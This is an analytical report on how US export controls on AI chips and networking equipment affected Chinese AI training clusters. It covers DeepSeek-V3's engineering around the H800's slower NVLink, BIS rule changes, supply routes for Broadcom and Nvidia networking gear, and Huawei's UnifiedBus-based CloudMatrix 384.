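V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and it uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s in 256 servers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). NVLink's 400 GB/s is the total for both directions, and DeepSeek achieved about 160 of the 200 GB/s available in each. Its engineers say the eight InfiniBand cards in each server compensate for the slower NVLink, although Nvidia's own H100 servers also have eight.

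The H800's slower NVLink made tensor parallelism inefficient, so DeepSeek avoided it during training. One 470-megabyte exchange in Llama 3.1 405B, for example, takes roughly 2.4 milliseconds at the H800's 200 GB/s and 1.0 at the H100's 450 GB/s. DeepSeek instead divided V3's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Tensor parallelism would also have spread the model's data over more chips, so DeepSeek's engineers first had to reduce the memory training needed.

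Spreading the experts over eight servers created heavy traffic between the servers, because the eight experts that V3 selects for a token could all be on different ones. To reduce this traffic, DeepSeek had the sending chip transmit only one copy of a token to each server, where a chip passes it on over NVLink to the chips that hold the selected experts. DeepSeek also changed V3's selection rule so that no token goes to more than four servers.

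If *t* is the time to send one token over InfiniBand, sending a separate copy to each of eight experts takes 8*t*. Eight experts picked at random would be on about 5.3 of the eight servers on average, so sending one copy per server takes about 5.3*t*. The four-server limit reduces this to at most 4*t*.

The InfiniBand cards limited the speed of this traffic, so an H100's faster NVLink would have made little difference. Even at its reduced speed of 160 GB/s, NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as an InfiniBand card. DeepSeek calculated that it could pass each token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without delaying the InfiniBand traffic. V3 needs an average of only two per server when a token's eight experts are on four servers.

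DeepSeek still found that expert traffic took about as long as the computation. If the chips had computed and communicated in turn, they would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek therefore developed a scheduling method called DualPipe, which handles two batches of text at once. One batch moves forward through the model while the other moves backward, the stage in which the chips calculate gradients. While a chip computes for one batch, the network carries data for the other. DeepSeek reported that all the expert and pipeline traffic could overlap with computation this way. DualPipe required each chip to store two copies of its share of the parameters.

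Moving the data also took up part of each chip. An H800 has 132 processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them, or 15%, for communication. These blocks passed tokens between InfiniBand and NVLink, moved data in and out of memory buffers and added up the experts' results. In those 20 blocks, the parts designed for matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the computation in training, went unused. DeepSeek asked chip makers to move these communication tasks to a separate processor and to let software treat the two networks as one.

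Finally, DeepSeek compressed the data by sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that part of the traffic. It kept 16 bits for the results because they needed more precision. Its engineers also designed a logarithmic 8-bit format that was more accurate than standard 8-bit formats in their tests, but they decided against using it because converting the numbers could add 50% to 100% overhead to communication.

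The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, and its main phase lasted less than two months. In DeepSeek's own tests, the finished model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each chip sustained 432 trillion operations per second, or about 44% of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers, slightly more than the 40% Xu and colleagues assume for H100s. However, DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process twice as fast, so the chips were further from their true limit than the 44% figure suggests.

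### How large the cluster could have grown

DeepSeek's design of eight separate InfiniBand networks, or planes, can connect up to 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek connected only 2,048. In a fat-tree layout, that many chips would need about 96 switches, compared with 768 for the full design.

The design didn't slow training. DeepSeek rearranged the same cluster as a more conventional single network and compared the two. The eight-plane version processed 272.8 billion tokens per day and the single network 272.5 billion, a difference within normal measurement variation.

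DeepSeek's engineers attribute the smaller size to "policy and regulatory constraints" but don't name the rules. The most obvious candidate is the end of legal H800 sales in late 2023, which would have prevented DeepSeek from buying more of them. The supercomputer control may also have contributed, since IFP considers even the existing cluster a likely breach. DeepSeek gives no technical reason for stopping at about 2,000 chips.

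Its engineers did describe one technical shortcoming in their ConnectX-7 network cards. They wanted each card to have several ports, each on a different plane, so that a single message could use several planes at once, but the ConnectX-7 could not fully support this. Nvidia's next model, the ConnectX-8, supports four planes.

### The time to generate one token

Slow links can reduce performance more when a model generates text. The model produces one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can start. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek calculated the shortest possible time per token on two kinds of network.

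The calculation assumes that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, one for each of 32 users, for example. Each token goes to nine experts: the eight that V3 selects and one that every token uses. A token consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way to an expert and two bytes each on the way back. For each layer, a chip's traffic is therefore:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers = about 6.05 megabytes

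A 400 Gb/s InfiniBand card carries 50 GB/s, so this takes 121 microseconds. DeepSeek assumes that the chips alternate between two batches, computing for one while they communicate for the other, and that the computation takes no longer than the communication. Each layer then takes twice 121 microseconds, or 242. V3 has 61 layers:

61 × 242 microseconds = 14.76 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second

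For comparison, DeepSeek used Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips in one rack through NVLink at 900 GB/s in each direction. The same 6.05 megabytes then take 6.72 microseconds:

61 × 2 × 6.72 microseconds = 0.82 milliseconds per token, or about 1,200 tokens per second

At these speeds, a 10,000-token answer, including the model's reasoning, would take almost two and a half minutes over InfiniBand and about eight seconds over rack-scale NVLink. The difference also affects training, because developers have reasoning models generate many answers and then train the models on the best ones.

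DeepSeek calls the faster figure purely theoretical, and a real rack would fall well short of it. The 18-fold gap is the ratio of 900 to 50 GB/s, and other delays matter more once the transfer takes only 6.72 microseconds. Even within one server, DeepSeek measured a delay of 3.3 microseconds for a tiny message over NVLink. A 72-chip rack would also have to put three or four of V3's experts on each chip, instead of one. Each expert has about 44 million parameters per layer, so reading three or four of them from a GB200 chip's memory, at roughly 8 terabytes per second, takes about 20 microseconds. That alone would reduce the rack's advantage from 18 times to about six.

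The calculation also does not measure the effect of the 600 GB/s test, because it does not compare the H800 with the H100. When V3 generates text, DeepSeek spreads it over at least 320 chips in 40 servers and sends traffic to and from the model's experts directly over InfiniBand, so faster NVLink within each eight-chip server would have changed little. The gap between China's eight-chip servers and Nvidia's 72-chip racks is larger, but the processing power of the GB200 chips in those racks would have kept them out of China whatever their link speed.

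### Why BIS dropped the test and then returned to link speed

In October 2023, the Biden administration moved to stop sales of the modified chips (Fortune, 2023). BIS removed the 600 GB/s threshold from 3A090 because it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The new limits, in force from 17 November 2023, used total processing performance, which is calculated much like the earlier score, and performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip. BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from getting the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. In a reply to a public comment, BIS wrote that it was keeping the link-speed measure, but the limits that the same document describes for the revised 3A090 do not include one.

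A chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more now needed a licence even if its links were slow. The rule immediately covered the A800 and H800. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to fall just below a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

Nvidia redesigned its chip again. The resulting H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, but its NVLink runs at the full 900 GB/s, according to published specifications.

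| Chip | Processing score | NVLink, both directions | Over the October 2022 limits? | Over the October 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

The H20 would have been legal even under the 2022 rule, which restricted only chips that reached both a link-speed threshold and a processing threshold of 4,800. The H20's processing score was less than half that, so it didn't become legal because BIS dropped the link-speed test. To restrict the H20 through link speed, BIS would have needed a rule that covered chips with fast links whatever their processing score.

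The H20's low processing power makes it poor for training, but generating text depends more on how fast a chip can move data. IFP estimated in 2025 that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at running models, and that Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any other circuits that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to Nvidia's description, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later, it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and purchase commitments.

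The 2022 rule exempted a powerful chip if its links were slow, whereas the 2025 letter could restrict a weak chip because its links were fast. Taken literally, Nvidia's description of the letter could also cover its switch chips, which move much more data than an H20, but nothing in the description suggests that the government meant to include them. The letter applied only to Nvidia, though the Commerce Department restricted AMD's MI308 at about the same time.

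By late July, the US government had signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). The January 2026 rule for the H200 does not limit link speed.

### A weak limit or good software?

One explanation for DeepSeek's success is that the limit was too weak. CSIS takes this view, arguing that BIS overestimated the importance of link speed and chose a test that manufacturers could easily avoid. It suggests that companies could sell chips with configurable speeds, but this example is unconvincing because the 2022 wording covered any chip that a buyer could reprogram to run faster. Nvidia didn't need to do this, because it could legally sell the H800, which had all of the H100's computing power for AI. IFP notes that the H800 stayed on the market for nearly seven months.

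V3 may be an unusually favourable case, since its design avoids the kind of traffic that most needs NVLink. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, usually relies on tensor parallelism, which creates that traffic. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, would take roughly 10% longer with the H800's NVLink than with the H100's, assuming that none of the extra communication overlapped with computation. Its chips would normally combine results four times in each of 126 layers, or 504 times per batch. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, the slower links add about 1.3 milliseconds to each exchange, or 0.66 seconds in total. Eight H100s at 40% of their peak speed would need about 6.3 seconds to process that batch. (Eight chips cannot hold the model, but dividing its layers among more groups of eight leaves the ratio unchanged.) A developer could make up for the slowdown by buying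 about 10% more chips.

However, a fixed limit removes a larger share of link speed as chips improve. The A800 lost a third of the A100's NVLink speed, and the H800 lost more than half of the H100's. Each GB200 chip has an NVLink speed of 1,800 GB/s, counting both directions, so Nvidia would have had to remove about three-quarters of it to stay within the 2022 limit. The limit's small effect in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to its effect on later chips, especially in systems that join 72 or more of them.

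The other explanation is that good software can make up for slow links. DeepSeek's results support this but also suggest a limit. Overlapping communication with computation can hide all of the communication only if it takes no longer than the computation. By DeepSeek's own estimate, the two took about the same time in V3, so software could have hidden little additional communication. If its InfiniBand cards had been half as fast, communication would have taken twice as long as computation, and each training step could have taken up to twice as long. DeepSeek might have found other ways to reduce communication, but it had already limited where tokens could go and compressed much of the data. A cap on the speed of network cards might therefore have hurt V3 more than the cap on NVLink did.

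DeepSeek's papers can't show exactly how much the slower NVLink cost, because the company did not train the same model on H100s for comparison. The 20 reserved processing blocks give a rough upper limit for one part of the cost. If all of them had been free for computation, DeepSeek might have saved up to 15% of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $850,000 at its assumed rate of $2 per hour. But an H100 cluster would also need to pass tokens between InfiniBand and NVLink, so only part of this sum would be due to export controls. The engineering cost is harder to estimate, because DeepSeek's total of $5.6 million for training V3 excludes earlier research and experiments, which would include most of the work of adapting to slower links.

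Generalising from one company is also risky. DeepSeek wrote its own training software and designed V3 around its hardware, which many developers could not do. Published accounts may also favour successes like DeepSeek's, because a Chinese lab that lost months to slow links would have had little reason to write a paper about it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, while Meta used more than 16,000 for Llama 3.1 405B, so V3's results don't show whether the same methods would work as well at that scale.

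DeepSeek's chief executive cited a different obstacle from link speed, saying in a remark quoted by IFP that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The design of DeepSeek's cluster is consistent with his account, since its network had room for eight times as many chips as the company installed.

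## What foreign networking gear do Chinese clusters use, and how do they get it?

DeepSeek trained V3 using Nvidia InfiniBand cards and switches. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have built larger clusters on Ethernet, where Broadcom is the leading maker of fast switch chips. Most of this equipment probably reached China through legal trade, because US suppliers rarely need a licence to sell it to ordinary Chinese companies. Investigators have found signs of evasion, mostly involving AI chips. Their clearest networking example is a small order for a hospital, which may have been legal.

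### Clusters that Chinese operators have described

Chinese operators have described several large clusters in engineering papers and talks. They usually give a cluster's size and link speed, but often don't say who made the parts.

| Cluster | Period | AI chips | Network | Link speed | Switch chip | Network card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Fire-Flyer 2 | Built in 2021 | 10,000 Nvidia A100s | InfiniBand | 200 Gb/s, shared by eight chips | Nvidia | Nvidia ConnectX-6 |
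| ByteDance, MegaScale | In use by 2023 | 12,288 from Nvidia's A100 generation | Ethernet | 200 Gb/s per chip | Broadcom Tomahawk 4 | Not named, probably Nvidia |
| Alibaba, HPN | By 2024 | Up to about 15,000 per pod, H800s | Ethernet | 400 Gb/s | Not named | Not named |
| Tencent, Astral | Since July 2023 | 128K connected, 512K planned | Ethernet | 400 Gb/s per chip | 51.2 Tb/s, maker not named | Not named |
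| DeepSeek, V3 cluster | 2024 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | InfiniBand | 400 Gb/s per chip | Nvidia | Nvidia ConnectX-7 |
| China Telecom, TeleChat cluster | By 2025 | About 8,000 Huawei Ascend chips | Ethernet | 200 Gb/s | Not named, probably Huawei | Not named |

DeepSeek built its Fire-Flyer 2 cluster before the US controls on AI chips. It chose InfiniBand because RoCE was less mature at the time, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024). Each switch had 40 ports, so a two-layer fat-tree could connect 40²/2 = 800 endpoints with 60 switches. DeepSeek built two of these networks, joined them with a few links and connected all eight AI chips in each server through one shared network card.

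The cluster needed 122 switches. DeepSeek estimated that Nvidia's standard design would have needed 1,320, and that the network would have made up 17% of the cluster's price instead of 3%. The cheaper design worked because DeepSeek had planned the cluster mainly for models with fewer than a billion parameters, which need little communication. Each chip's share of the card's bandwidth was only 25 Gb/s, compared with 400 Gb/s per chip in the V3 cluster.

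ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is unusually open about its switches. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states that the switches contain Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, a 25.6 Tb/s chip with 64 ports of 400 Gb/s. The switches form three layers. Each switch in the bottom layer splits 32 of its ports in two, so it can serve 64 network cards at 200 Gb/s. A cluster of 12,288 AI chips with one card each therefore needs 192 switches in the bottom layer, 192 in the middle and 96 at the top, or 480 in total.

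Jiang and colleagues don't say who made the network cards, but they mention turning on a card feature called "adap_retrans", which resends lost data sooner. Nvidia's cards have a setting with a very similar name.

To run Ethernet at this scale, ByteDance wrote its own congestion control algorithm. With the standard method, switches paused traffic too often when many chips exchanged data at once. ByteDance's algorithm measures the round-trip time of messages and also reacts to congestion warnings from the switches.

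Alibaba's network, HPN, connects about 15,000 AI chips in two layers, where operators would typically need three, according to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a conference talk summary. Each network card has one port on each of two parallel networks, or planes, so a 400 Gb/s connection becomes two of 200 Gb/s. A 51.2 Tb/s switch chip then has 256 ports instead of 128, which raises the limit for a two-layer fat-tree from 8,192 endpoints to 256²/2 = 32,768. A 25.6 Tb/s switch chip would reach only 8,192 with the same method, so Alibaba must be using 51.2 Tb/s switch chips if it gives each AI chip 400 Gb/s and keeps full bandwidth between the two layers.

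### Why weaker AI chips need more network

Tencent has the largest of these networks. By 2025 it had connected 128K (131,072) AI chips in two groups and was extending the network to 512K, according to *Astral* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The full design has 20,480 switches, the same number as a standard three-layer fat-tree with 51.2 Tb/s switch chips. The part already connected needs about 5,100 switches if it has full bandwidth throughout.

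Meng and colleagues do not name the maker of these switch chips. They say a switch vendor supplied the formula for spreading data over different paths, so Tencent did not develop everything itself. The maker is most likely Broadcom, because it was already shipping 51.2 Tb/s chips in volume when Tencent began deploying Astral in July 2023 and had few competitors at that speed.

US limits on AI chips are one reason Tencent needs so many switches. Its engineers write that the AI chips available in China have much less computing power than Nvidia's best, and that Tencent could compete only by connecting at least half a million of them. An H20, for example, has less than a sixth of an H100's processing power. An operator that replaces one H100 with six H20s, each with its own network card, needs six times as many network cards and ports for slightly less computing power. Controls on AI chips have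 therefore increased Chinese demand for US networking equipment, which the same controls mostly do not restrict.

Operators also depend on their suppliers after delivery. Of the failures Tencent recorded, network card errors caused 15%, switch settings 14%, switch bugs 7% and optical fibres 7%. Faulty AI chips caused only 2%. Tencent can correct the switch settings itself, but it needs replacement cards and may need a vendor's help with switch bugs.

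That help mattered when a training job on 8,000 chips froze without a useful error message. Several dozen Tencent engineers spent 26 hours replacing and restarting machines in batches. The problem went away, but they still didn't know the cause. Maintenance records then pointed to an update of Nvidia's driver software, and Nvidia's experts helped confirm that this was the cause.

### What has replaced the older clusters

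The clusters in these papers are no longer the newest in China. ByteDance was already building larger clusters in September 2023 with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800 and H20.

State-owned operators have moved towards Huawei. China Telecom trained an earlier version of its TeleChat language model on 640 A100s, but trained the model's successors on up to about 8,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips at a data centre in Shanghai, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). The servers use RoCE at 200 Gb/s, with a feature called NSLB that spreads traffic across the links. Huawei uses the same abbreviation for a feature of its own switches, so the switches are probably Huawei's too. China Telecom may have replaced much of its foreign networking equipment when it changed its AI chips.

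China Telecom is now buying on a larger scale. Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026), a column in a Chinese state newspaper, cites a trade outlet's report of a tender for about 5,248 AI servers. At eight chips per server, that would be about 42,000 chips. China Telecom wants to arrange the servers into supernodes, which use fast links to join chips from several servers into one computing unit. The column presents the tender as a test of Chinese technology, but a server order doesn't show which chips the switches will contain.

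Many of these state orders could go to Chinese suppliers. *China's CNY2tn data center plan puts domestic AI chips at the core* (Gao, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing is preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, partly to rely less on US chip suppliers.

### The state survey of Broadcom switches

The published papers describe only a few clusters. A Chinese government survey appears to cover many more data centres, but the only public account of it is a Financial Times report from September 2026, which Reuters could not verify.

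Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees China's state-owned companies, spent several weeks asking how widely state-controlled data centres use Broadcom switches. SASAC's preliminary finding was "as much as 90%".

A 90% share for Broadcom is hard to accept as an average for all switches in state data centres. Huawei is one of the largest sellers of data-centre switches in China and uses its own chips, so Broadcom's share should be well below 90% unless state companies buy far less from Huawei than other customers do. Because the figure is given as "as much as" 90%, it could instead be the highest among several groups of data centres, or it could cover only the fastest switches.

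The result also depends on what SASAC counted. Suppose a data centre has 100 switches of 51.2 Tb/s with Broadcom chips in its AI cluster, and 400 switches of 0.1 Tb/s with Chinese chips that staff use to manage the machines. Broadcom chips would then be in 20% of the switches but provide more than 99% of the capacity.

Even an accurate figure would cover only equipment already in use, some of which could be many years old. It would show how much state companies might have to replace, but not what they are buying now. The survey also reportedly covered only switches, so it is little help in judging dependence on foreign network cards. And it didn't include private companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which own some of China's largest AI clusters.

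The Financial Times reported that SASAC might respond with informal guidance telling state-run data centres to use fewer Broadcom switches, as part of a campaign to use Chinese chips in the public sector. State-backed data centres are already barred from using Nvidia products, according to the same report. SASAC oversees only state-owned companies, so private operators could presumably keep buying Broadcom's chips.

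Such guidance could hurt some Chinese companies. H3C and Ruijie can legally build switches around Broadcom chips, and any vendor that had already committed to buying those chips would have fewer customers for its switches.

If the 90% figure is roughly right for fast switches, a US ban would badly disrupt state data centres in the short term. It would also force them to buy from Chinese suppliers, achieving the aim of the proposed guidance much faster.

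### Legal and illegal versions of each supply route

Foreign networking equipment can reach Chinese users in at least five ways. Each can be legal, depending on the product, the buyer and what the seller knows.

| Route | Legal example | Example that breaks US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sale | A distributor sells Ethernet switches under code 5A991 to a private cloud company | A supplier knowingly sells 4A994 equipment for a supercomputer without a licence |
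| Inside a server | An H20 server arrives with its network cards before April 2025, when it needed no licence | An H100 server arrives without a licence |
| Reseller | A company with no Nvidia contract resells a switch that needs no licence | A reseller hides that the real buyer is on the Entity List |
| Listed institute | A supplier obtains a licence before it delivers | A supplier delivers any product under the EAR without a licence |
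| Rental abroad | A Chinese company rents a cluster from an operator that has all the licences it needs | An operator obtains restricted chips for a Chinese customer without a required licence |

### Ordinary sales

Broadcom trades with China largely openly. ByteDance named the company's chip in a published paper, which it would have had little reason to do if it had obtained the chips illegally. American and Chinese cloud companies have also tested some of Broadcom's newer technology, a version of the Tomahawk 5 with the optical parts built into the chip's package, according to The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*.

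The Next Platform also explains that they want the newest chips because one switch chip can do the work of six chips with half its capacity. Building a 128-port switch from 64-port chips, for example, takes four chips with 32 outward-facing ports each and two more to connect them.

The supercomputer control could still have affected some sales to ByteDance. IFP's method puts the control's limit at about 1,300 A100s, and MegaScale used more than nine times as many. Ethernet switches under code 5A991 are normally outside the control, but a supplier that knowingly sold encryption-capable network cards for the cluster after October 2022 may have needed a licence. ByteDance's paper doesn't say when the cards arrived or which model they were, so it gives no evidence of a violation.

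### Cards that arrive inside servers

Many network cards reach China inside complete servers. An and colleagues count nine in Nvidia's own A100 server. IFP estimated that Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s. If each H20 had its own card, these orders alone would have involved as many network cards. The true number is lower because some H20s share a card and Nvidia did not deliver every order.

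Smuggled servers can also bring in network cards. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced charges against four people over a scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the department, 400 A100s reached China, and law enforcement stopped a planned shipment of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. Machines like these need fast network cards to work as a cluster, but the charges focused on the AI chips.

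That focus makes sense, because the chips are the reason such a machine is strictly controlled, but it means smuggling cases provide little information about networking equipment. A smuggler has no reason to hide an Ethernet switch that an ordinary Chinese company can buy legally, and an investigator who finds network cards inside a smuggled server can build the case on the AI chips alone.

### Resellers and the hospital's InfiniBand switch

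Chinese public institutions publish notices of many of their purchases, and these occasionally mention networking equipment. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, found that universities and research institutions had obtained at least 56 restricted US-designed AI chips for about 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million).

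The buyers were in at least six cities, from Beijing to Kunming. Restricted chips were often part of large orders with many other products, which makes the chips hard for US regulators to notice. The sellers were often regional companies with no known authorisation to sell Nvidia's products. For example, a state research institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

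Selling Nvidia products without Nvidia's authorisation does not by itself break US export rules. A reseller without an Nvidia contract can still sell products that need no licence, while even an authorised distributor needs a licence for a restricted chip. Some of the hardware could have entered China legally. For example, one university's tender asked for two A800s, which Nvidia could export without a licence until October 2023, though a later resale within China may need one.

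The networking example in C4ADS's review is an order for an AI platform at a Peking University hospital. The order included Nvidia's QM9700, a Quantum-2 InfiniBand switch, as well as Dell storage equipment and a Huawei server. C4ADS says the networking hardware "is subject to U.S. export controls".

This is probably true in a narrow sense, since the EAR also cover products that need no licence for China. But a switch made outside the United States falls under the EAR only if it meets certain tests for US parts or technology. Nvidia's InfiniBand business comes from Mellanox, which did much of its development in Israel. Nvidia's equipment may well meet the tests, but C4ADS doesn't discuss whether it does.

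C4ADS's evidence also doesn't establish that the sale was illegal, though its wording could suggest it was. C4ADS gives no export control code for the QM9700, and only 4A003.g would require a licence whoever the buyer was. It claims only that the university has indirect ties to China's defence industry, not that the university is on the Entity List. A hospital's AI platform would need a closer military connection than that to fall under the rules for military users.

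The supercomputer control is unlikely to apply either. The notice lists the equipment as one lot and doesn't give the number of switches. A single QM9700 can connect 64 servers with one card each. Even if every server held eight H20s, the cluster would have 512 chips and about 38 petaflops by IFP's method, below the limit of 200.

The licence requirement therefore depends mainly on whether Nvidia's switch falls under 4A003.g. If it does, this order is a sign that InfiniBand equipment reaches China without the required licence, unless BIS granted one. If it doesn't, the hospital's purchase was probably legal.

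C4ADS's findings involve small quantities. The 56 AI chips would fill seven servers, while Tencent has connected more than 130,000 chips. The number of restricted chips is certainly higher than C4ADS found, since private companies don't have to publish their contracts and a notice may not list every part. The review is therefore better evidence that a reseller route exists than of how much equipment passes through it.

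### A purchase by a listed institute

A sale to an organisation on the Entity List is easier to judge, because the supplier needs a licence whatever the product's code. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a purchase by the Shandong Computing Center, also known as the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which BIS added to the list in 2021.

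In June 2026, the centre awarded a supplier in Tianjin a contract for Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. The notice lists the quantity as "one batch" and the price as 148,500 yuan, or about $22,000, which would buy only a few machines. It lists the brand as Yixin, the supplier's own, so a search for Nvidia as the brand would miss the order.

According to Radio Free Asia, the standard RTX 5090 needs a licence for China, but Nvidia has made other versions for the Chinese market, and it is unclear from the notice which one the centre was buying. Nvidia's Chinese website lists places to buy the DGX Spark, so ordinary customers can get one legally. Because of its status, the Jinan centre can't do the same unless its supplier has a licence.

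The DGX Spark also contains a ConnectX-7 network card, according to Nvidia's specifications. If the supplier delivered the computers without a licence, a listed supercomputing centre received current Nvidia network cards in breach of US rules. The award notice does not prove that the supplier delivered the computers or that it lacked a licence, though BIS generally applies a presumption of denial to such licence applications. A few desktop computers would add very little to a supercomputer's network.

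This example shows how hard the Entity List is to enforce inside China. The product was openly sold, the supplier was Chinese and the contract was small. Nvidia might have had no contact with the buyer.

### Clusters rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use foreign networking equipment without bringing it to China. When a Chinese developer rents a cluster in Malaysia, for example, the operator supplies the switches and cards along with the AI chips. The cluster can include equipment that Nvidia would need a licence to sell to a Chinese data centre, such as racks that join 72 AI chips through NVLink.

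Nvidia has told data-centre operators that Chinese customers may make up no more than 49% of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, which cites a November 2026 Financial Times report. Nvidia's sales staff communicated the policy, which does not appear to be set out in an official document.

The 49% limit is a company policy, so an operator that exceeds it does not necessarily break the law. It also restricts the share of Chinese customers rather than the amount of equipment they can use. If Nvidia measures the share in AI chips, an operator with 40,000 chips could still rent 19,600 to Chinese companies, almost ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. An operator that found more customers elsewhere could accept more Chinese ones.

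The US licence requirement of 19 November is legally binding, but it covers the AI chips and not ordinary switches in the same buildings. A Chinese developer that loses access to rented AI chips also loses the network that comes with them, and may have to build more of its clusters in China, where it would need its own switches and network cards.

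## How does Huawei connect its own AI chips?

Huawei's Ascend AI chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei joins hundreds or thousands of them in one very fast scale-up network and sells the result as a SuperPoD. CloudMatrix 384, the system its engineers have described in most detail, has more computing power than an Nvidia NVL72 rack, but it uses five times as many AI chips, 25 times as many switch chips and almost four times as much electricity. This approach reduces Huawei's need for foreign networking equipment, but it can't increase the number of AI chips China makes.

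### UnifiedBus

Eric Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that Huawei began researching UnifiedBus in 2019, the year BIS put the company on the Entity List. Huawei lacks access to the most advanced chip factories, and Xu expected mainland China to stay behind in manufacturing for a relatively long time, so the company decided to connect more chips.

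Huawei connects its AI chips with UnifiedBus, which uses one protocol for all the traffic that an Nvidia server splits among PCIe, NVLink, and InfiniBand or Ethernet. In the Nvidia server, data often has to change protocol on the way. With UnifiedBus, an AI chip can read a value directly from another chip's memory, even in a different rack, or request the transfer of a large block. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a link controller that Huawei can reuse in its AI chips, general processors and switches. The controller includes a co-processor that moves data and adds up results without using the AI chip's compute cores. DeepSeek has asked chip makers for a similar co-processor.

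### The three networks of CloudMatrix 384

CloudMatrix 384 is a cloud service that runs on the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which Huawei launched in March 2025. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 48 servers in 12 racks, with four more racks for switches. Each server holds eight of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and four of its Kunpeng processors. The system has three separate networks.

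| Network | What it connects | Speed in each direction | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedBus | All 384 AI chips and 192 processors | 392 GB/s per AI chip | Tensor and expert traffic, shared memory |
| RDMA, using RoCE | AI chips in different SuperPoDs | 50 GB/s per AI chip | Training and serving across SuperPoDs |
| Management | Servers and the rest of the data centre | 50 GB/s per server | Administration, storage, outside traffic |

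UnifiedBus is almost eight times as fast as the RDMA network. Per chip, it is nearly twice as fast as the H800's NVLink and a little slower than the H100's, but those NVLink networks normally join only eight chips.

A 910C consists of two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. Each die has seven UnifiedBus links of 28 GB/s, which gives 2 × 7 × 28 = 392 GB/s per chip. Each server has seven switch chips, and each of these has 16 links to a second layer of switches. The server's outgoing capacity therefore equals that of its eight AI chips:

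7 switch chips × 16 links × 28 GB/s = 3,136 GB/s = 8 × 392 GB/s

The second layer has seven separate planes of 16 switch chips each. Every chip in this layer has 48 ports, one for each server. The UnifiedBus network uses 48 × 7 = 336 switch chips in the servers and 7 × 16 = 112 in the switch racks, or 448 for 384 AI chips. It can't grow beyond 48 servers without switch chips with more ports or a third layer.

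The two layers connect through 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links. If all the links are optical and each 400 Gb/s transceiver carries two, they need 5,376 transceivers, counting both ends. A two-layer RDMA network needs four more per AI chip, or 1,536, for a total of 6,912.

### How much speed is lost between servers

In Huawei's tests, its AI chips exchanged data almost as fast between servers as within one. One die read another's memory at 167 GB/s within a server and 164 GB/s between servers, and wrote to it at 137 and 135 GB/s. The loss was no more than 3% in any test. By contrast, DeepSeek's Nvidia H800s communicated between servers at less than a third of their speed within a server.

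Delay increased more, from 1.2 microseconds within a server to 1.9 between servers for 512-byte reads, and from 1.3 to 2.1 for writes. Zuo and colleagues consider this increase negligible because AI workloads depend mostly on bandwidth.

A more realistic test used the traffic of a mixture-of-experts model. With experts spread over 256 dies, sending tokens to them took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 on H800s connected by RDMA. Collecting the results took 149 microseconds, compared with 360 on the H800s. However, the bandwidth for sending tokens fell from 71 GB/s per die with eight dies to 54 GB/s with 256, which Zuo and colleagues describe as a scaling bottleneck in their software.

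### Serving DeepSeek-R1

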